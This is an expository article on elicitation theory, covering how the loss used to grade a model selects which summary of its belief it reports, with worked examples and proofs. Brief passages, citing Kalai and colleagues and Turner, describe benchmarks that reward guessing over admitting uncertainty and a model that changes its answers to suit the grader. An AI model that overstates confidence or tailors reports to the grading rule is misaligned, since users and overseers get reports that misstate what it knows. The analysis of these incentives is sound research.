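# Which summary of its beliefs a training loss pushes a model to report

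## One belief, many possible answers

Elicitation theory is a branch of statistics and economics that studies how the rule for grading an answer affects which answer an uncertain person should give. It began with weather forecasting in 1950, and researchers have since applied it to finance and machine learning. It applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train and compare them by grading their answers. When a model is unsure but must give one answer, the grading rule determines which answer scores best.

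Suppose a language model is asked how many days a repair will take. Based on what it knows about the job, the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to 1 day, 0.20 to 2 days, 0.25 to 3 days and 0.20 to 10 days. The repair might take 10 days if the workshop has to order a part. These probabilities are the model's belief distribution. Whether a neural network has beliefs in any richer sense is a separate question that takes experiments to answer. The model's output is its report, which here must be a single number.

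There are several reasonable candidates:

| Summary | Definition | For the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | the single most probable answer | 1 day |
| Median | the smallest answer with at least half the probability at or below it | 2 days |
| Mean | the average of the answers, weighted by probability | 3.5 days |
| 90 per cent quantile | the smallest answer with at least 90 per cent of the probability at or below it | 10 days |

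The median is 2 days because the probabilities of 1 and 2 days add up to 0.55. Adding the probability of 3 days brings the total only to 0.80, so the 90 per cent quantile is 10 days. The mean is 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.5 days, a duration to which the model gives no probability.

All four are defensible replies to "what do you think?", and which one is useful depends on who is asking. Someone betting on the exact day wants the mode. A firm that has many such repairs a year and rents a replacement machine by the day should budget with the mean. Someone about to promise the repaired machine to a customer needs to know about the ten days. People usually don't specify which of these they want when they ask.

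### The same knowledge under different grades

Human forecasters have the same problem. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on surveys that ask experts for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Some experts may give their mean and others their median or mode, and a reader of the survey can't tell which they gave.

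Gneiting ran a simulation to show that, under some error measures, a forecaster who uses no information can beat one who knows the true distribution. He generated a volatile asset price, where each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero, and had three forecasters predict it a day ahead. The statistician knows that day's variance and forecasts the true mean. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05, so neither uses any information. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist wins when error is measured as a share of the forecast, and the pessimist wins by a factor of about eighteen when it is measured as a share of the actual price.

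Then Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows exactly what the statistician knows but looks at the grading rule before he answers. His belief about the price stays the same, but his report depends on the rule. For squared error he reports the mean, as she does. For absolute error he reports 0.455 times the mean, and for error as a share of the forecast, 2.366 times the mean. For error as a share of the actual price he reports a number barely above zero. He ties with the statistician on squared error and beats all three rivals on the other measures.

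Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for a forecast without saying what kind, then grade it with an arbitrary measure. The person asking should either tell the forecaster the measure beforehand or name the summary they want and grade with a measure that suits it. People who ask a chatbot questions rarely specify a measure or a summary.

### Losses, optimal reports and what it means to elicit

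A loss is a rule L(r, y) that assigns a penalty to the report r once the outcome y is known. Scores and rewards are the same thing with the sign reversed, so that large is good. The model has to report before anyone knows the outcome, so what matters is the expected loss: the penalty for each possible outcome, weighted by the probability that the belief distribution gives it. The optimal report, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is the one that makes this smallest:

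$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}[L(r, Y)]$$

where Y is the unknown outcome and follows the belief distribution.

Two possible reports for the repair are 1 day and 3.5 days. Under right-or-wrong grading, where a miss has a loss of 1 and a hit has a loss of 0, the report of 1 day has an expected loss of 0.65. The report of 3.5 days is sure to miss, so its expected loss is 1. Under squared error, the report of 1 day has a loss of 0 if the job takes one day, 1 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three and 81 if it takes ten, for an expected loss of 17.4. The report of 3.5 days now does better, with an expected loss of 11.15. Most of the change comes from the ten-day case, which has a much larger loss than the other misses under squared error but the same loss under right-or-wrong grading. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), a paper on language models that write out numbers, presents it as well established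 that the mean is optimal for squared error, the median for absolute error and the mode for right-or-wrong error.

A loss elicits a summary if, for every belief distribution under consideration, that summary is the unique optimal report. One case is not enough to show this, because different summaries can have the same value. If a model is certain that the repair will take 2 days, the mode, median and mean are all 2, and nearly any sensible loss makes 2 the best report. The choice of loss matters when the model is unsure, and most when the belief is lopsided, as in the repair example. A summary is elicitable if at least one loss elicits it, which is not true of every summary.

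A model could also report all four probabilities instead of a single number, and some losses can grade that kind of report. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true belief gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that such rules need the entire distribution as input, whereas language models in conversation mostly make plain assertions. "It will take two days" leaves out the other three possibilities and their probabilities, and no grading rule can recover them from that sentence alone.

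What the grader can observe also limits what it can elicit. In the repair example, the grader only has to wait and count the days. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder case, in which a drug company has a belief about the fraction of patients that its new drug helps, and a regulator can try the drug on only one patient. The company reports a number μ, and the regulator pays it 1 − (μ − x)², where x is 1 if the drug works on that patient and 0 if it doesn't. The company's probability that x will be 1 equals the mean of its belief about the fraction, so it expects to earn the most by reporting that mean. The regulator can't elicit anything more from one patient's result. It could elicit more with more patients, but no finite number would be enough for the median or the mode.

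### From weather forecasts to loss functions

People worried that a grade might distort the answer long before there were language models. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, wrote that forecasters might end up "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that the bureau grade these by squared error. A forecaster who then gave only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would be "fooling nobody but himself". In 1971 Savage characterised the family of losses, including squared error, that make the mean the best report. Osband studied the general question of which summaries a loss can draw out, in work from 1985 that Gneiting calls fundamental and that was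 still unpublished when Gneiting wrote. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting's article, whose journal version appeared in 2011, brought these results together and presented them to working forecasters. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a 2024 survey by Frongillo and Waggoner, makes the link to machine learning explicit by identifying proper scoring rules and the loss functions that train models as the same mathematical object.

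### Where a score acts on a language model

Developers grade a language model at several stages, and the grade works differently at each.

During pretraining, the model predicts an enormous amount of text piece by piece. Its report at each step is a probability distribution over possible next pieces, and the training loss depends on how much probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

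Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes a complete answer, and a grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks the result) gives it a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The grader generally sees only the text of the answer, so if the model writes "two days", the reward depends on those words, not on what else the model believes about the repair.

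Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, act more indirectly. Running a benchmark changes no parameters, but developers look at the results when they decide which training recipe to keep and which version to release. Over many such decisions, the benchmark's grading rule shapes the models that people end up using. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that signals its uncertainty correctly and one that always guesses. A benchmark that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" will rank the guesser higher. A developer who picks the top scorer has then selected for guessing, perhaps without meaning to.

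Different training stages can reward different reports of the same belief. The pretraining loss scores a full distribution, so a model does well by keeping some probability on ten days. If a later stage grades single answers as right or wrong, the model gets no credit for that probability, and the best report becomes "one day".

### What it means for a loss to push

Squared error pushes a model towards the mean in the sense that the mean has the lowest expected loss. This depends only on the loss and the distribution, so it does not guarantee that training will get the model to report the mean.

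The model may be unable to express the answer that the loss favors. Frongillo and Waggoner note that fitting by squared error gives the mean for each case only if the set of functions the model can choose from includes one that outputs those means. A model that had to give the same number for every job would give the average over all jobs, which would be wrong for this one. The answer format can also rule out the mean. If the model may reply only in whole days, it can't answer 3.5, and 3 and 4 tie for the lowest expected squared error, at 11.4.

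Minimising right-or-wrong loss directly over a set of examples is generally intractable, according to Frongillo and Waggoner, so practitioners train on a smoother substitute loss and convert the model's output into an answer. Whether that answer is the mode depends on whether the substitute and the conversion are compatible.

The theory describes a forecaster who picks the best report for a given belief, whereas training averages the loss over outcomes that occurred. Suppose that repairs like this one took five days on average in the training data. Squared error then pushes the report towards 5, even if the probabilities the model would otherwise give have a mean of 3.5. The two targets agree when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which isn't guaranteed.

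The word "elicit" usually applies to people, who can understand an incentive and respond to it. In *Elicitation from different perspectives*, Jessica Hullman found it unusual, though not necessarily wrong, to hear machine-learning researchers speak of a loss "eliciting" information from an algorithm. With people, she writes, a proper scoring rule can fail because they don't see that honesty is in their interest. She mentions an experiment in which participants who got clear information about the incentives were less truthful than those who were told nothing about the rule. A model doesn't need to understand the incentive, because the training algorithm changes its parameters directly.

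So a model can come to give the optimal report without trying to score well. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded output, and that a trained system need not care about reward or even represent it. That seems right about what the mathematics implies, but it doesn't rule out a system that does aim for a good grade, and today's language models are trained on plenty of text about grading before they receive any reward. A model with a habit of answering "one day" and a model that answers "one day" because it expects right-or-wrong grading would behave identically as long as the grading stayed the same. If both were told that they would now be graded by squared error, the model aiming for a good grade might switch to 3.5 at once, while the other would keep answering "one day" until further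 training changed the habit.

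## How the choice of loss selects the mean, the median, a quantile or the mode

In the repair example, the model could defensibly report 1, 2, 3.5 or 10 days. Each of these answers is optimal under some simple loss, and the proofs take only a few lines. Most require only checking whether the expected loss rises or falls when the report increases slightly.

### Four simple losses

Under squared error, (r − y)², the expected loss changes at a rate of 2(r − E[Y]) as the report r increases, where E[Y] is the mean of the belief distribution. The rate is negative below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it, so the mean is the unique best report. For the repair that is 3.5 days. The expected loss also splits into two parts:

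$$\mathbb{E}[(r-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (r-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$$

The first part is the variance of the belief, 11.15 here, and no report can reduce it. The second part is the extra loss from reporting something other than the mean. It is 2.25 for a report of 2 days, 6.25 for 1 day and 42.25 for 10 days.

Absolute error, |r − y|, selects the median because the best report depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away the outcomes are. Suppose the report is 1.5 days and is raised by an hour. The error grows by an hour if the job takes 1 day, which has probability 0.35, and shrinks by an hour if it takes 2, 3 or 10 days, which together have probability 0.65. The extra hour therefore lowers the expected loss. At 2.5 days, 0.55 of the probability lies below the report and 0.45 above it, so an extra hour raises the expected loss. The best report is 2 days, the median.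 If the job with the ordered part took 20 days instead of 10, the mean would rise to 5.5, but the median would still be 2.

Absolute error can produce ties. If exactly half the probability lay at or below 2 days and the next possible outcome were 3, every number from 2 to 3 would give the same minimum expected error. So, strictly speaking, absolute error elicits the median only among beliefs that have a single median.

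To get other quantiles, the loss has to treat overestimates and underestimates differently. The tilted absolute error, which forecasters also call the pinball loss, does this with a level α between 0 and 1:

$$L_\alpha(r,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-r) & \text{if } y\ge r\\ (1-\alpha)\,(r-y) & \text{if } y<r\end{cases}$$

With α = 0.9, each day by which the report falls short adds 0.9 to the loss, and each day by which it overshoots adds 0.1. As the report r increases, the expected loss changes at a rate of (1 − α)P(Y ≤ r) − αP(Y > r), which simplifies to P(Y ≤ r) − α. The expected loss therefore falls until P(Y ≤ r) reaches α, which happens at the α quantile. Between 3 and 10 days the rate is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, so the loss is still falling, and the best report is 10 days. This loss would suit someone promising the machine to a customer if each day of delay past the promise did nine times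 the harm of a day's needless waiting.

The repair has only four possible outcomes, so many quantile levels give the same report. For instance, every level strictly between 0.80 and 1 gives 10 days. *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality* (Halkiewicz, 2025) proves that different levels always give different reports when the belief is a continuous distribution without gaps. It also gives an example in which different levels give the same report because some probability is concentrated on a single value.

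Under right-or-wrong loss, the expected loss of a report is one minus the probability of that answer, so the best report is the mode, here 1 day. This result doesn't depend on any order or distance between the answers, so it also applies to answers such as names or cities, where a mean or a median wouldn't make sense. The answers must be discrete, though, because on a continuous scale every exact value can have probability zero.

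A model that can produce samples from its belief can find its best report from those samples, without any of this algebra. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) advises users with sampled forecasts to take the average if squared error matters for their decision, and the median if absolute error does. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training data for predicting how long a language model's output will be for a given prompt. The same prompt can lead to outputs of very different lengths. Under absolute error the target is the median length for that prompt, but a single observed length is only one random draw, so the researchers generate several outputs for each prompt and use their median length as the training label.

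### Errors measured as percentages

Businesses often state errors as percentages. Gneiting lists three surveys of organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used absolute percentage error and no more than 10 per cent used squared error. Absolute percentage error is |r − y|/y, the miss as a share of the actual value, so a one-day miss counts as 100 per cent on a one-day job and 10 per cent on a ten-day job.

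The expected loss is the sum of p(y)/y × |r − y| over the possible outcomes, where p(y) is the probability of outcome y. This is the expected absolute error with p(y)/y in place of p(y). So the best report is again a median, but of a reweighted belief in which large outcomes count for less. For the repair, the new weights are 0.35 for 1 day, 0.10 for 2 days, 0.083 for 3 days and 0.02 for 10 days. One day has 63 per cent of the total weight, which makes it the median and the best report.

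The same equivalence holds when fitting a model to data. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) show in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that finding the best model under absolute percentage error is equivalent to regression with weighted absolute error.

Relative error, |r − y|/r, divides by the report instead. Here the reweighting goes the other way, although that is harder to see because the report appears twice. It helps to rewrite the loss as

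$$\frac{|r-y|}{r} = y\,\left|\frac{1}{y}-\frac{1}{r}\right|$$

which is absolute error between reciprocals, with a weight of y. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the outcomes but leaves the middle one in the middle, so the best report is the median of the belief after multiplying each probability by its outcome. The weights for the repair become 0.35, 0.40, 0.75 and 2.00. The ten-day outcome now has 57 per cent of the total, and the best report is 10 days.

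The table gives the expected loss of five reports under all six losses, with the lowest value for each loss in bold.

| Report | Right-or-wrong | Squared | Absolute | Tilted, α = 0.9 | Share of actual value | Share of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | **0.65** | 17.4 | 2.5 | 2.25 | **0.45** | 2.50 |
| 2 days | 0.80 | 13.4 | **2.2** | 1.70 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 3 days | 0.75 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
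| 3.5 days | 1.00 | **11.15** | 2.6 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 10 days | 0.80 | 53.4 | 6.5 | **0.65** | 4.53 | **0.65** |

The belief is the same in every column, but a reader who saw only the answers "1 day" and "10 days" would probably guess that they came from two models with different beliefs about the job.

Percentage errors are one case of a general result that Gneiting proves: multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome gives the same kind of summary as before, taken from the reweighted belief. Squared percentage error, (r − y)²/y², therefore gives a mean of the reweighted belief, which for the repair is about 1.3 days. Weights that depend on the report need separate treatment. Squared relative error, (r − y)²/r², gives E[Y²]/E[Y], or about 6.7 days. Weights that depend only on the question are harmless in this respect. If repairs of expensive machines count double whatever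 happens, the loss for each such repair doubles for every possible report, and the best report stays where it was. (It can still matter to a model that is too simple to get every case right and has to trade some off against others.)

A forecaster therefore can't generally do best on several of these measures at once. The United States Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls it impossible to design estimates that minimise both, because each has a different target.

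The mean of a total is the sum of the separate means, but the same need not hold for medians, modes or other quantiles. Suppose the workshop takes on two independent repairs and has the same belief about each. The mean is 3.5 days for each job and 7 for the total. The median is 2 days for each job but 5 for the total, the mode is 1 for each and 4 for the total, and the 90 per cent quantile is 10 for each and 13 for the total. A model trained with absolute error that answered "2 days", "2 days" and "5 days altogether" would seem to have added wrongly, even though all three answers came from one coherent belief.

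The choice of loss matters to forecasters of retail demand when they want forecasts for individual shops to sum to the regional forecast. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) gives a skewed example with two unrelated products. The best forecast for each product is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under absolute percentage error. The corresponding forecasts for their total are 4, 3.672 and 2.674. Under absolute percentage error, the best forecast for the total is therefore almost twice the sum of the two individual forecasts.

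### All the losses that give the same summary

Squared error isn't the only loss that makes the mean the best report. Savage's result of 1971 says which others do. Apart from some smoothness conditions, they are exactly the losses of the form

$$L(r,y) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(r) - \varphi'(r)\,(y-r)$$

where φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Statisticians call these Bregman losses or Bregman divergences. To picture one, draw the curve φ and its tangent line at the report r. The loss is the height of the curve above that line at the outcome y. With φ(t) = t², the formula gives squared error. If φ is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the mean is the only best report.

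One direction of the proof follows from the derivative of the expected Bregman loss with respect to r, which is φ″(r)(r − E[Y]). For any φ with positive curvature φ″, this derivative is zero only at the mean.

The proof of the other direction uses a method that Gneiting names after Osband. It considers any smooth loss that elicits the mean, and a belief with only two possible outcomes, a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is flat in the report r at the belief's mean m, so p times the slope of the loss for outcome a, plus 1 − p times its slope for outcome b, is zero. By the definition of the mean, p(m − a) + (1 − p)(m − b) is also zero. The slope at m divided by the distance from the outcome to m is therefore the same for a and b. Since this holds for any a, b and p, the slope of the loss in r must equal h(r)(r − y), where the function h doesn't depend on the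 outcome y. Integrating this gives the Bregman form, with h as the curvature of φ.

*On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* gives a version of the characterisation for predictions based on data, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) restates it as "if and only if" under mild conditions. Savage also showed that squared error is the only Bregman loss, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the size and direction of the miss. It is therefore the only choice for anyone who wants the mean and wants a two-day miss to count the same on a short job as on a long one.

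All Bregman losses have the same best report, but they can rank two poor reports differently. Choosing φ(t) = −log t gives the loss y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which economists call QLIKE and use to grade forecasts of market volatility. In the repair example, its expected value is lowest at 3.5 days, as with squared error. But expected QLIKE is 1.63 for a report of 1 day and 0.78 for 10 days, so it ranks 10 days as better. Squared error ranks 1 day as better, with an expected loss of 17.4 against 53.4 for 10 days. This matters because trained models rarely reach the optimal report, so the choice of loss might change which of two imperfect models scores better.

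Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain such disagreements by showing that every loss in this family is a weighted average of simpler losses, each of which scores a single yes-or-no decision. They use an investor as their example, but the repair can illustrate this too. While its machine is away, a firm can rent a replacement by the day or pay a flat fee equal to θ days' rent. It pays the flat fee if the reported repair time is above θ. If the report and the actual time fall on the same side of θ, the firm has chosen correctly and loses nothing. Otherwise, it has wasted the difference between θ and the actual time, in days' rent. Squared error gives equal weight to every possible θ. QLIKE gives θ a weight of 1/θ², so most of the weight is on small values, where a report of 1 day leads to the wrong decision.

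Some popular measures fall outside the family, including the Gini score, which insurers use to judge how well a model separates high risks from low ones. Delong and Wüthrich find that it contains weights that depend on the model's own predictions, so the score in effect applies a different measure to each model. They warn that choosing between models by this score may mislead if the aim is to estimate means.

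The losses for quantiles have a similar description, which Gneiting credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000). Under mild conditions, a loss makes the α quantile an optimal report exactly when it has the form

$$L(r,y) = \big(\mathbf{1}(r \ge y) - \alpha\big)\,\big(g(r) - g(y)\big)$$

where **1**(r ≥ y) is 1 if the report is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is a function that never decreases. If g is strictly increasing, and the belief has only one α quantile, no other report does as well. These are the generalised piecewise linear losses. They amount to the tilted absolute error on a stretched or squeezed scale, and stretching the scale doesn't matter because it leaves the order of the outcomes alone.

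Developers often train a model to predict the logarithm of a quantity when its values range widely, then convert the prediction back. Under absolute error, the best prediction for the repair is still the median, 2 days. Under squared error, the best prediction becomes the mean of the logarithms, which converts back to 2.4 days instead of 3.5. So a developer who switches to a logarithmic scale to make training more stable also changes which summary the model learns to report, unless the loss belongs to the quantile family.

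Halkiewicz shows that averaging the tilted losses for the 25 per cent and 75 per cent quantiles gives the tilted loss for the 50 per cent quantile. The best report under this average is therefore the median, which can differ from the average of the two quantiles. For a standard exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, the median is 0.693 and the average of the two quantiles is 0.837. A model has to make two reports to give both quantiles.

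### Between the mean and the median

Some losses select summaries that have no everyday name, such as the expectile. An expectile minimises expected squared error with a weight of α on underestimates and 1 − α on overestimates, the same weights that the pinball loss applies to absolute error. At α = 0.5 it is the mean. At α = 0.9, the expectile for the repair is 7.5 days, while the 90 per cent quantile is 10 days. Like the mean, an expectile depends on how far away the outcomes are, so it would rise if the longest repair took 20 days.

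Huber loss is a blend of the two symmetric errors. It grows with the square of the miss up to a threshold a, and in a straight line beyond it:

$$L_a(r,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 (r-y)^2 & \text{if } |r-y|\le a\\ a\,|r-y|-\tfrac12 a^2 & \text{if } |r-y|>a\end{cases}$$

The best report usually lies between the median and the mean, and it depends on the threshold. For the repair, a threshold of 1 day gives 2.2 days and a threshold of 3 days gives 2.6. With a threshold of 6.5 days or more, the best report is the mean, 3.5 days, because no outcome is more than 6.5 days from it. Halkiewicz proves that, for a broad class of skewed statistical models, no two thresholds share an optimal estimate.

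Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose Huber loss without first deciding which summary its forecasts should report. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) recounts that the bureau asked its forecasters for a single maximum temperature each day but had no policy on whether it should be a mean, a median or something else. The public seemed content with forecasts that were off by one degree and annoyed by misses of four or five, but seemed to find a nine-degree miss hardly worse than an eight-degree one. From these reactions, a team at the bureau decided that five one-degree errors should score better than four perfect forecasts and a four-degree error, and that a nine-degree error followed by a perfect forecast should score better than errors of eight and four degrees.

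Absolute error fails the first test, with an average of 1 for the five small errors and 0.8 for the alternative. Squared error narrowly fails the second, at 40.5 against 40. Huber loss with a threshold of three degrees passes both. Choosing a loss this way seems reasonable when the users are the general public. The choice also indirectly determines which summary of a lopsided belief a forecaster should give, though few readers of a weather forecast could say what that summary is.

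### Why the uninformed forecasters won

The same results explain the odd scores in Gneiting's simulation, where the optimist always forecasts 5, the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, and Mr. Bayes fits his report to each measure. The statistician's forecast, the true mean of the price, changes from day to day but averages 1 in the long run. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Share of actual price | Share of forecast |
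|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician reports means, and squared error is the only one of the four measures for which the mean is the best report. The price is heavily skewed, with mostly quiet days and a few wild ones, so it falls below its mean about 68 per cent of the time. The median, which minimises expected absolute error, is only 0.455 times the mean. On a day when the mean is 1, the statistician's forecast of 1 is well above the median and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 is well below it. Their expected absolute errors are almost the same, though the pessimist's is slightly lower.

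When the error is divided by the forecast, a large forecast reduces the score by enlarging the denominator. The optimist's average error is 4.35, which gives a score of 0.87 when divided by his forecast of 5. The pessimist's average error is only 0.96, but dividing it by his forecast of 0.05 gives a score of about 19. The score can't exceed 1 when a forecast is too high but has no upper limit when it is too low, so Mr. Bayes forecasts more than twice the mean.

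Dividing the error by the actual price produces the strangest column. Any ordinary forecast is wrong by an enormous percentage when the price is almost zero, and such days are common enough to make the expected score infinite for every positive forecast. In a finite run, the average depends mostly on the few days with the lowest prices, when the error is roughly the forecast divided by the price. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the size of the forecasts. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and his score is nearly 100 times as high. Mr. Bayes gets the best score by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day, although he is wrong by about 100 per cent each time.

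These results don't mean the statistician's knowledge was poor. Gneiting also graded the forecasts with a range of Bregman losses, and the statistician's were optimal under all of them. If asked for medians, she would have multiplied each forecast by 0.455 and beaten the pessimist on absolute error, with 0.86 against his 0.96.

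## Summaries that no single loss can draw out

The mean, the median and the mode of a finite list each have a loss that makes them the best report. Someone waiting for the repair might instead want to know how unsure the model is, and could ask for the variance of its belief or the probability that its best guess is right. The model could calculate either number from its belief, but no loss that grades one number against the actual length of the repair will make either of them the best report for every belief.

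### Osband's condition

The obstacle is a condition that Osband identified in 1985. If one report is optimal for two beliefs, it is also optimal for any mixture of them. A mixture M of two beliefs P and Q is the belief of someone who thinks that P is right with probability λ and Q is right with probability 1 − λ. The expected loss of any report s under the mixture is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L(s,Y)] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[L(s,Y)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L(s,Y)]$$

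Suppose r is the unique best report under both P and Q. Any other report makes both terms on the right larger, so its expected loss under the mixture is also larger. So if an elicitable summary has the same value for two beliefs, it must also have that value for every mixture of them.

The mean passes this test, because any mixture of two beliefs with a mean of 3.5 days also has a mean of 3.5 days. The variance fails it, because certainty that a quantity is 0 and certainty that it is 10 both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. A loss that made a variance of 0 the best report for both certain beliefs would also make it the best report for the even mixture.

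No single loss can draw out the top-answer probability either. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.6 that the workshop will have to order a part, and another gives it 0.4. Both have a top-answer probability of 0.6, but an even mixture of the two has 0.5. The problem arises because a grader who receives only the number 0.6 doesn't know which answer it refers to.

### Asking for more than one number

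A grader can still elicit the variance by asking for two numbers, because the variance equals the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y, and squared error can elicit both means. The loss is (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)², where r₁ and r₂ are the two reports. For the repair, the best reports are 3.5 and 23.4, which give a variance of 23.4 − 3.5² = 11.15.

A model can also report the variance directly, provided that it reports the mean as well, but the loss needs some care. One might ask for an estimate a and a variance v, and grade them by how well v predicts the squared miss, using the loss (v − (y − a)²)². The model can then improve its score by choosing an estimate whose squared miss is easier to predict. For the repair, the best pair under this loss is an estimate of about 5.7 days and a variance of about 15.9, and both are wrong. This loss works better:

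$$L((a,v),y)=\log v+\frac{(y-a)^2}{v}$$

Whatever positive number the model gives for v, the best a is the mean, because a appears only in a squared error. With a at the mean, the expected loss is log v plus the true variance divided by v, which is lowest when v is the true variance. (The formula breaks down for a model that is certain, since v can't be zero.)

Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give a general recipe for such losses. It uses the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve, which for squared error is the variance. The recipe turns a loss that elicits some summary into a new loss that elicits both the summary and the original loss's Bayes risk. The top-answer probability is one minus the Bayes risk of right-or-wrong loss, so a loss can elicit it alongside the mode. This principle underlies rewards that train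 a language model to give an answer and a confidence together.

Banks have a similar problem with expected shortfall, the average outcome over a given share of the worst cases. For the repair, the worst 40 per cent of cases include the ten-day outcome, which has probability 0.20, and another 0.20 of probability from the three-day outcome, so the expected shortfall is 6.5 days. No loss can elicit expected shortfall alone, but Fissler and Ziegel showed that a loss can elicit it together with the quantile where the worst cases begin, which here is 3 days.

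### Elicitation complexity

The elicitation complexity of a summary is the fewest numbers that an elicitable report can contain and still determine the summary. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash generalised it. A summary can fail Osband's condition and still have a complexity of one. The square of the mean fails the condition because certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both give 1, but their even mixture gives 0. Its complexity is one because the grader can ask for the mean and square it.

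Without a restriction on the reports, every summary would have a complexity of one. In the repair example, the first three probabilities are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.25, and they determine the fourth. A model could interleave their digits into the number 0.322505, and the grader could unpack it and apply a proper scoring rule to the full distribution. Frongillo and Kash show that a more general encoding can pack any distribution over the real numbers into one number. Such a code would be useless for training, which works by small adjustments, because nearby numbers can represent very different beliefs.

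Frongillo and Kash therefore mostly count only identifiable reports. A report of k numbers is identifiable if k equations, each setting the expected value of some expression to zero, all hold at the correct report and at no other. For the mean, the expression is y − r. Such equations usually come from setting the slope of a smooth loss to zero, so the restriction allows most losses that people would use in practice. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate $\Gamma$-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) considers a different restriction, that reports be Lipschitz continuous, meaning a small change in belief can move the report only by a proportionately small amount.

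With reports limited to identifiable ones, and graded against a single outcome, the counts for sufficiently varied beliefs are:

| Summary | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Mean, or any one quantile | 1 |
| Variance | 2 |
| Expected shortfall | 2 |
| Top-answer probability, with three or more possible answers | 2 |
| Skewness (how lopsided the belief is) | 3 |
| Kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) | 4 |
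| Entropy, with n possible answers | n − 1 |

The count for the top-answer probability depends on allowing a slightly wider class of reports, because the mode isn't identifiable, and on letting the grader score the answer and its probability jointly. The original 2008 definition required each number to be elicitable by itself, and under it the top-answer probability among 1,000 answers needed 999 numbers.

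Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a belief is, still takes many numbers to elicit under either definition. With n possible answers, it takes n − 1 numbers, as many as eliciting the whole distribution. Someone who wants a single measure of a model's uncertainty from scored reports can elicit the top-answer probability with far fewer numbers.

The results for skewness and kurtosis are from October 2026. Frongillo and Kash had asked in *On Elicitation Complexity* whether the nth central moment, the mean of (Y − E[Y])ⁿ, needs n numbers. Jia (2026) proved that it does in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*. This is surprising because two equations identify the mean and the nth central moment together, whatever n is. For the mean m and the fourth central moment c, the equations require y − m and (y − m)⁴ − c to each have an expected value of zero. Anyone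 who knew the belief could use these equations to check a reported pair, but no loss on a single outcome makes the correct pair the unique best report.

Using more than one outcome can reduce how many numbers the model has to report. Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes from the same distribution has an expected value equal to the variance. If the grader sees both outcomes, it can score a single reported number by its squared error against that quantity, and the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the variance. This doesn't work for a repair that happens only once, because there is no second outcome.

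### The mode of a continuous belief

When the possible answers form a finite list, right-or-wrong loss is essentially the only loss that elicits the mode, whereas many losses elicit the mean and many elicit the median. Right-or-wrong loss doesn't work on a continuous scale, because every exact value has probability zero. The mode on such a scale is the point where the probability density is highest.

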